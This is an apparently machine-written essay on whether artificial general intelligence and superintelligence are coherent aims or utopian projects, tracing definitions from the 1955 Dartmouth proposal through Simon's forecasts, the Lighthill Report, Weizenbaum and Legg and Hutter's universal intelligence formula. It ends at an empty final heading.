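# Is building AI that exceeds human intelligence a coherent aim or a utopian project?

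## The aim, and what "incoherent" and "utopian" would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in practically all cognitive domains. For decades, only a small group of researchers talked seriously about building either. Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist who surveyed the dispute over AGI for *Science*, found the term "AGI" in OpenAI's mission, DeepMind's vision statement, and policy documents of the British and American governments. She also found that AI researchers disagree about what the term means and whether it is coherent.

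Critics of the aim tend to treat two complaints as one. They say that nobody can explain what surpassing human intelligence would mean, and that companies use the promise of it to excuse harm done today. Either complaint could be true without the other, so each should be assessed separately.

### Seventy years of wordings

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, August 1955) asked for ten men and two months to work on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its four signatories wanted machines that use language, form concepts, solve "problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The word "simulate" suggests matching people rather than exceeding them, but the proposal specifies no level of ability to reach and no way to tell when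 the work is finished. The signatories expected a significant advance in one summer. Others in the field soon made bolder forecasts, which failed.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good moved the aim from matching human intelligence to exceeding it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything, since one that was superhuman only at engineering would be enough. But it does need a premise that Good didn't supply about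 the size of the improvements, because there is no explosion if each generation improves on the last by less and less. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

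The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) warned of an unstoppable arms race set off by self-replicating factories and automated armies. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious. He thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably already mean surpassing it, because a machine with human abilities would not tire and its owner could copy it instead of educating another for twenty years. Google DeepMind researchers now cite the paper as the origin of the term, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition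 without the words "industrial or military". Without them, a definition about replacing workers and soldiers reads like one about minds in general.

The people who spread the term had not read Gubrud. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel liked the echo of g, the general factor, which statistically summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He acknowledged the term's weaknesses, since no real system is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence is. The book's definition makes no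 comparison with human beings and covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones.

The current word for the upper end of the ambition is "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used it since the late 1990s to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. This is close to Good's idea, except that Bostrom writes "practically every" where Good wrote "all".

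Companies define the aim more narrowly. Mitchell recounts that researchers limited the definition to "cognitive tasks" after learning that it is far easier to build a machine that beats people at chess than a robot that folds laundry. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", while OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

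| Wording | Compared with whom | Match or exceed | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and colleagues, 1955 | Humans, unspecified | Match | Every feature of intelligence |
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | Far exceed | All intellectual activities |
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain | Match or exceed | Industrial and military operations |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Nobody | Neither | Varied problems, including new ones |
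| Bostrom | The best human minds | Far exceed | Practically every field |
| Hassabis | Humans, unspecified | Match | Nearly all cognitive tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Exceed | Most paid work |

If "humans" is left unspecified, matching them could mean doing whatever one ordinary adult can do, which is fairly modest, or doing every task that some human can do. A machine that did the latter would outclass any individual who has ever lived, since nobody is at once a leading surgeon, poet and number theorist. On that reading, Hassabis's wording already describes something superhuman, though it sounds like matching.

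Wording also changes the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human review, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the questions, because automation requires firms to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But framing the question differently, with the definition unchanged, also shifted the estimates by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues report that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so definitions do not explain all the disagreement.

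### Four ways an aim can be incoherent

Suppose a town council resolves to make its town the best in the county, but one councillor wants quieter streets and another wants livelier ones. Until they agree on how to weigh quiet against liveliness, their aim has *no clear meaning*, because no fact about the town could show that they had succeeded.

Many people who study minds doubt that "more intelligent than a human" has a clear meaning. Cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence, Mitchell writes, and most cognitive scientists would deny that intelligence is a quantity on a single scale that someone could increase. They see a mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. Many also doubt that the "cognitive" part can be separated from the body and from the society in which a person learns. The psychologist Alison Gopnik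 goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She gives an example of a trade-off between abilities. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, and for the same reason they are poor long-term planners.

Mitchell's "most cognitive scientists" is her own judgement, not the result of a poll. Even if it is right, a vague term can still name a real difference. People can tell basketball players from jockeys by height without knowing exactly how tall a man must be to count as tall. But height is one quantity, and mental ability may be many. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports a similar point from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats level and generality as separate dimensions.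 On his account, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Current systems have a jagged profile, with ability far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. To rank such a system against a person, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts.

A system that is ahead of humans on every ability is ahead however one weights those abilities. Good's definition has this form and Bostrom's nearly does, so although superintelligence is the more extreme aim, it is better defined than AGI, which covers only a "wide range" of tasks. Gopnik's trade-offs still give reason to doubt that a single system could be best at everything, but that is a doubt about feasibility rather than meaning.

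An aim can also be clear but have *no measure*. A family that resolves to keep fewer secrets from one another than their grandparents did knows what it means, but will never be able to count the secrets. For AGI, Burnell and colleagues concede that there is "no clear framework for measuring progress". The existing tests leave out much of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people, and many are public, so a system may have seen the answers in training. Mitchell recalls scholars who predicted that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation, but machines have since done all three without it. Those earlier milestones lacked construct validity, meaning that they did not measure the quality people took them to measure.

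Other aims are *impossible in principle*. Finding the largest prime number is a clear goal, and mathematicians keep finding larger primes, but Euclid proved that there is no largest one. Similarly, rising scores on AI tests do not by themselves refute an argument that human-like AI is impossible. A critic has to find a mistake in the argument or build the machine. Mitchell's own doubt about Good's explosion is more modest. She suggests that an intelligent system may have no easy way to improve its own software, just as people cannot easily re-engineer their brains. This falls short of a proof of impossibility, and the comparison is shaky because engineers can copy and edit a program in ways that nobody can copy or edit a brain.

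Finally, an aim can be *useless as a guide*. "Buy low, sell high" is clear, measurable and possible, but it doesn't tell a trader what to buy. The Dartmouth proposal was more useful because it broke its aim into seven topics that people could start working on. Today's aim gives less consistent guidance. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models already count as general. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet and should learn far better than people do from far less reading. An engineer who agrees with Agüera y Arcas would build on the present design, while one who agrees with Bach has reason to look for another. Lawmakers face a similar difficulty. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

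An aim is coherent if it has a clear meaning, nothing rules it out in principle, and people can measure progress towards it and use it to decide what to do next.

### What would make the project utopian

To call AGI a utopian project is to say that its backers justify it by an ideal future and use that promise to excuse harm to people in the present. This is more specific than the ordinary use of "utopian", which often means little more than "unrealistic". To support the charge, a critic has to identify the ideal the backers describe and the actual harm they use it to excuse, and show that no failure would change their belief. If the backers set a new date whenever they miss one, and change the definition of AGI when a machine disappoints, that is evidence that failure doesn't change their belief. If they name in advance a result that would make them give up, and then do give up when it comes,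 that is strong evidence against the charge.

Good's paper has some utopian rhetoric but few other marks of a utopian project. Good opens his abstract by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, a promise large enough to outweigh almost any sacrifice. But he did not use it to excuse any particular sacrifice, he expected society to change in an "unimaginable" way rather than an ideal one, and he gave a date, which has passed. Gubrud is even less utopian, since he allowed that a golden age of plenty seemed possible but added that nobody knew how to organise one. Both men were writing about roughly the same machine, so a definition of AGI cannot settle whether the project is utopian, which depends on what its backers promise and what they excuse.

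A finding that the aim is coherent doesn't settle whether the project is utopian either. A government that digs a canal has a clear plan, can count the miles dug and knows what to dig next. But the project is also utopian if the government floods a dozen villages, tells the people there that the canal will end poverty for ever, and keeps telling them so after the canal has opened and they are still poor. The town council's resolution is the reverse case, because it is muddled but harmless. The two questions are still related, because a promise is hard to disprove when its main term has no fixed meaning and its backers can always say that they meant some other machine.

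### The two camps

Critics of the aim hold that it has no clear meaning because human intelligence has none, and that it works mainly as a promise. Gopnik calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan", and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace its pursuit to a family of utopian movements that they label TESCREAL. The science journalist Musser took up the complaint about meaning in September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it. He argues that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties, so anyone who draws a precise line now has just decided that "enough is enough". He does not argue that the project is utopian, a claim that rests on different evidence.

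Defenders see surpassing human cognition as an engineering process already under way. They do not think the human level is a natural boundary; Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point". On this view, the vagueness of "AGI" is a reason to build better measures. Burnell and colleagues took this approach in March 2026, proposing to test a system separately on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and report what share of a representative sample of adults it beats on each. A single score would hide uneven abilities. They do not claim that their account of cognition is definitive. They consider the present lack of clarity a danger because it leaves the benefits and risks of future systems poorly understood and makes it harder for governments to write sensible rules.

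## The General Problem Solver and its critics, 1955 to 1976

Within a few years of the Dartmouth proposal, three researchers had written a program that they thought might grow into a general intelligence. They were Allen Newell, a computer scientist; Herbert Simon, who had trained as a political scientist; and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. They first wrote a program that proved theorems in logic, and then the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon (1958) described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. According to the National Academies Press's profile *Allen Newell*, GPS set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

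### How the program worked

GPS used means-ends analysis, which people use all the time. Someone who wants to visit a distant town sees that the obstacle is distance and thinks of the car. If the battery is flat, getting a new one becomes a goal that has to be met first. GPS did the same with symbols. It compared the expression it had with the one it was supposed to produce, picked out a difference, and looked up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation didn't fit the expression, GPS set a new goal of changing the expression so that it did.

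One of its puzzles was to turn the expression "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The letters stand for any statements whatever. Only certain rewriting rules were allowed, and three of them matter here. Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Rule 5 exchanges an "or" for an "and" with some negations added. Rule 6 turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B". GPS went as follows:

1. R stood on the left in the first expression and on the right in the target. For a difference of position the program had Rule 1, which gave "(if not P then Q) and R".
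2. The right-hand sides now matched, but on the left one expression had "if ... then" where the other had "or". The program tried Rule 5. That rule works only on an "or" or an "and", so GPS would first have had to get rid of the "if ... then", which was the problem it was already working on. It rejected this subgoal as no easier than the original one.
3. It tried Rule 6, which fitted, and got "(P or Q) and R".
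4. Only the order of P and Q was still wrong. Rule 1 gave "(Q or P) and R", which is the target.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces the full trace, which contains sixteen goals. The second step is the most interesting because the program dropped an approach for a sensible reason instead of trying every possible sequence of rules.

Newell and Simon thought the method was general because nothing in it was specific to logic. To give GPS a different kind of problem, a programmer described the new objects and operations and supplied a table of which operations reduce which differences, but left the procedure unchanged. The method also seemed to match how people think. When Newell and Simon asked students to talk aloud while solving such puzzles, the students often described similar steps. Pamela McCorduck, who knew both men, recalls in the *Allen Newell* chapter of *This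 Could Be Important* that the early programs seemed to confirm a belief, at least as old as Aristotle, that reasoning is the glory of human intelligence.

The General Problem Solver's weakness is its table, because whoever writes it must already know which differences matter and what to do about them. For most problems other than puzzles, working that out is the hard part.

### Simon's forecasts

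On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet lecture to American operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The lecture contained four forecasts for the next ten years. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

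The lecture also made a larger claim, with no date, that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon gave a date for a similar claim in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

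The deadline for the chess forecast was 1967, but the strongest programs of 1968 still played well below master level, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry on AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon had predicted. The theorem forecast took about as long to come true. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, although a person had thought of the conjecture. The music forecast is hard to score because critics disagree. Most psychological theories never became programs, but psychologists did start to explain behaviour by information processing inside the head, and AI contributed a good deal to that change. The 1965 forecast has still not come true, more than forty years after its 1985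 deadline.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of AI speculation, attributes the field's habit of bold prediction partly to its vague core assumptions. I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine fits that description better than Simon's forecasts do. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth signatories, gave a more specific explanation for the failed predictions in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. The inventors of GPS believed that any problem-solving ability could be fitted into their formalism. Had they been right, he thought, they might have met their predicted dates, "but regrettably they were mistaken". On this account the project was coherent enough, since it had a theory that people could use to decide what to build next and made predictions that anyone could check.

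Simon didn't state in advance what he would conclude if the dates passed without his forecasts coming true. Newell went back to work on the limitations of the early programs, and the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) describes three decades of effort to turn those programs into a general theory of the mind. Scientists normally respond this way when a promising theory is in trouble, but it means that the failed forecasts changed the research program without changing its aim.

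### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the theory behind GPS, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper he wrote for RAND in 1965, and then in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He denied that human skill consists of following rules, even unconscious ones. In his account, a strong chess player sees that the king's side looks weak and only then starts to count out moves. Dreyfus argued that GPS had no counterpart to this seeing, because its programmers had separated the essential features of a problem from the inessential ones before the program ran.

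He thought adding more rules would not help. In everyday life almost any fact can be relevant to almost any other, so a program would need rules for deciding which facts matter, and further rules for deciding when those rules apply. People escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a situation they already understand.

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, which pleased AI researchers. But the game had little bearing on his argument, which was about how people play. Deep Blue is a better test, and the evidence from it is mixed. It examined around 200 million positions a second, which no human does, so its success doesn't support the idea that people play chess by rapid calculation. But it does show that a machine can match the results of a skill without having that skill.

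The neural networks behind today's language models are a harder case for Dreyfus's argument. They learn patterns from examples, without anyone writing rules for what is relevant. Dreyfus deserves some credit here, since researchers made more progress on vision and language once they stopped trying to write the rules by hand. But these networks run on ordinary computers, so his argument worked against one way of programming a computer without establishing the general claim in his title.

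### Lighthill and the missing bridge

In Britain, the criticism came in a review for the Science Research Council, which funded most university science. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months on it. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), followed by comments from people in or near the field.

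Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which meant replacing people at particular jobs such as reading print or assembling products. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He found these two aims "perfectly clear, and perfectly distinct". Category B, the building of robots, lay between them. By robots he meant any devices or programs that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job, including general problem solvers. Lighthill thought AI was a single coherent field only if category B linked the other two by supplying them with results, and he concluded that it did not.

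Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If ten rules can apply at every step, there are a thousand possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten steps. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Means-ends analysis was supposed to reduce the search, but Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of chemistry to work out the structure of compounds from laboratory measurements. He wrote that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

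McCarthy answered that Lighthill's classification left out the main aim of AI researchers, which was to study problem solving itself, apart from its uses and apart from brains. He noted that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose comments appear in the same volume as Lighthill's survey, made much the same reply. McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and used the word "heuristic" for a device that reduces it.

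The first of these replies seems logically right to me, because Lighthill had defined basic research as a bridge and then criticized it for being a poor one.

The second reply is weaker because knowing about an obstacle does not provide a way around it. McCarthy also conceded that some people had been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics.

In 1968 he bet £250 that a computer would beat the chess master David Levy in a match within ten years, and he lost. Yet he wrote that he could not see how to set a date by which researchers must solve the chess problem or else count AI as a disappointment. That is a reasonable position on basic research, but it gives a funder no way to tell when to stop funding it.

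Several of the tasks that Lighthill was gloomy about have since been done:

| Task | Lighthill's view in 1972 | Later success | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Machines read bank cheques in the 1990s | Neural networks trained on examples |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Money "wholly wasted" | Dictation software on sale in 1997 | Statistical models, later neural networks |
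| Translation | Poor commercial prospects | Free online services in the 2000s | Statistics from translated texts, later neural networks |
| Master-level chess | Masters win easily | Deep Blue, 1997 | Very fast search, with expert chess knowledge built in |

Deep Blue fits Lighthill's analysis fairly well, since chess experts helped supply its judgement of positions, but the other three do not. Lighthill thought that machines could learn to recognise words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, because the number of combinations would overwhelm them. Later systems avoided this problem by gradually adjusting numerical settings to fit large collections of examples, which does not require searching every combination.

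His predictions about timing were much more accurate than the enthusiasts'. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He reported the opposite view, that nobody should expect highly general learning systems with a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century, and nobody built one in that time. His survey led British funders and academics to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade, so it may have caused some of the slow progress he predicted in Britain.

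### Weizenbaum on what machines ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was mainly concerned with what computers should be used for. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed by how much other people read into it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should not give some tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them.

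Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to an argument with two premises. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture all of human experience. The conclusion is that people should not give computers the tasks that call for understanding and empathy.

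McCarthy read the book as setting a limit on what machines can do, and the second premise does sound like one. Weizenbaum (1976) objected in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had set no bound on how intelligent a computer might become. He claimed that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien where certain human affairs are concerned. His main example was psychotherapy. He wrote that a surgeon needs some psychological distance from the patient while cutting, but should still keep a sense of the patient as a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, which he feared therapy by machine would do. He answered the argument that such a program might cure people by pointing out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders.

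McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) offered a counterexample to the alienness claim. People who are deaf and blind experience the world very differently from everyone else, but they still develop a similar outlook. This shows that a mind can manage with much less sensory information than usual. However, deaf-blind people have human bodies and grow up among other people, and Weizenbaum was concerned with the lack of that kind of life.

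McCarthy had a stronger argument when he asked who would apply the rule. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", and McCarthy wanted a definition that would let a poor graduate student be sure he was not guilty of it. He did not defend any existing program for psychotherapy, and he thought work on one premature until people understood mental processes better. He worried that critics would gain the power to approve or forbid research. Buchanan, who had worked on DENDRAL, had a similar complaint. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee, and Buchanan thought this would rule out almost anything interesting in energy, transport or communications. He preferred programs that can show their reasoning, so that a doctor or manager can overrule them and remain responsible.

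Weizenbaum's one checkable prediction was that large organisations, including governments, would use automatic speech recognition for snooping. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the American National Security Agency had software for turning recorded calls into searchable text.

No later success refutes Weizenbaum's moral objection. A program that relieved depression as reliably as a good therapist would show that machines can do the job, which he never ruled out. Evidence could still bear on part of his case, because researchers can ask patients whether they have come to see themselves as objects. If they have not, Weizenbaum loses his main reason for objecting to machine therapy in particular, though not the principle that it is wrong to treat a person as less than whole.

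## Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence in general

Newell and Simon called their program general but didn't define generality. Fifty years later, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a definition, though it didn't present a program. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine learning, wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and found that the common core was an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this idea as a formula that doesn't mention human beings. If the formula works, people and machines can be placed on the same scale, and "more intelligent than a human" has a clear meaning.

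### From a sentence to a number

An agent, in their sense, is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Their first example is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. Chess or running a shop can be described in the same way, with different observations and rewards.

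An agent's score in an environment is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1 in any environment. Rewards count from the first round, so an agent that learns slowly misses some of them.

Combining the scores is harder. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, and since there are infinitely many, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also yields 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58. 10 is the right answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should favour agents that reason this way.

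They don't claim that such reasoning always helps. In another of their examples, a stranger gives a player a banknote each time he says yes, but will shoot him if he says yes in the thirteenth round. A player too dull to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Nobody would call him the more intelligent player, which is why the formula averages over many environments.

To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K). The whole formula is:

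Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and fails almost everywhere else. A simple program that only remembers which action has brought the best reward after each observation would outrank it. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for handling information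 from the human senses, and they thought it possible that some learning algorithms already scored about as well as people.

### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Agent A is good at the first, and agent B is good at the other two.

| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
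| First (1 bit) | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Second (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.525 | 0.4875 |

A's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B's is 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.4875. A scores slightly higher because it does better than B where the weight is greatest.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language may have a built-in command for something that takes a page of code in another. Suppose that on a second reference machine the third environment takes 1 bit and the first takes 3. This reverses the weights, and B wins by 0.7125 to 0.2625, although neither agent has changed.

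Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching machines provably changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string of a trillion digits, but they matter much more in the formula, where K is an exponent. Ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and in the toy case two bits were enough to change the winner. Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

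Eight years later Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. For any agent, one can construct an environment that gives no reward for ever after the agent's chosen first action, and the maximum reward for ever after any other. There is a reference machine on which this one environment carries 99 per cent of the total weight. On that machine the agent scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. This is true even of AIXI, Hutter's own ideal of a perfect agent. Conversely, for any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing at all, there is a machine on which it comes as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine.

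Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't help, since somebody then has to choose the standard. Still, the proof is about the worst case, and it doesn't rule out that all the programming languages people actually use might agree on most of the comparisons anyone cares about. Legg and Hutter have given "more intelligent than" an exact meaning for each reference machine, with no principled way to pick one.

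Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does better than another in every computable environment, so the choice of weights matters. If two agents ever behave differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice where they first differ and punishes the second's, and another environment does the reverse. So "better at everything" makes sense only for some narrower set of tasks. The natural candidates are the tasks that people do or care about, but choosing them would make the definition depend on humans, which it was meant to avoid.

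### Scores nobody can compute, and rewards nobody chose

No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it to that of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so in practice people run a battery of tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that tests only approximate it.

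This is a good answer to the objection that the formula is meaningless because nobody can compute it, but it is less useful for measuring progress. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on turning the measure into a practical test. But any such test has to use a particular reference machine, so the problem of choosing one returns.

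Another objection is that reward is a narrow idea of success. People choose their goals, argue about them and sometimes give them up, whereas an agent in the formula only tries to maximize its reward. Legg and Hutter reply that this is less restrictive than it sounds. A dog in training may want nothing but treats, but its trainer can use them to teach it almost any trick, and the designer of an environment can likewise reward whatever they like. They admit that the model is artificial, because the universe doesn't hand out rewards. In people, the signal comes from inside, like the pain of touching something hot. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs.

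Legg and Hutter count understanding, creativity and consciousness towards intelligence only if they affect how much reward the agent collects. Under their definition, a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

For measuring ability, this seems defensible. We can measure how well someone plays chess without deciding whether chess is worth playing. But a machine could outscore every human on this measure and still be a bad thing to have built. A therapist who sees the patient as a whole person, as Weizenbaum demanded, would score no higher for it unless the environment rewarded it.

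### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some critics say that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorems show that every method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

A small case shows why. There are eight sequences of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. A player sees the first two digits and guesses the third. Each opening pair has two possible continuations, and any rule the player follows is right about one of them, so every rule is right on four of the eight sequences. For example, a player who always repeats the second digit is right as often as one who always guesses the other digit.

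Now suppose the two simplest sequences, 000 and 111, have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The player who repeats the last digit is right on 000, 111, 011 and 100, and scores 2/3. The player who switches scores 1/3. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorems in the same way, because their formula gives simple environments more weight. They allowed that somebody might prove a similar limit for agents that computers can run, but knew of no such result.

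The escape depends on the weights, which depend on the reference machine. It also depends on Occam's razor, which not everyone accepts as a foundation for a measure of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. Preferring simple hypotheses has served scientists well in the world they have studied, but no theorem guarantees that it will do so in every world.

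Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, revive the no-free-lunch argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They rate Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible", arguing that an agent with a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, has almost none left for each. But this assumes that the agent has to spread its energy evenly. The weights in the formula sum to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carry nearly all of the total, and an agent can concentrate on those. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as one likes to the score of AIXI, if only by storing AIXI's early moves in a table. The definition may well set an unreachable standard in practice, but that would be because such a table might be far too large to build, not because of the no-free-lunch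 theorems.

### Is any mind general?

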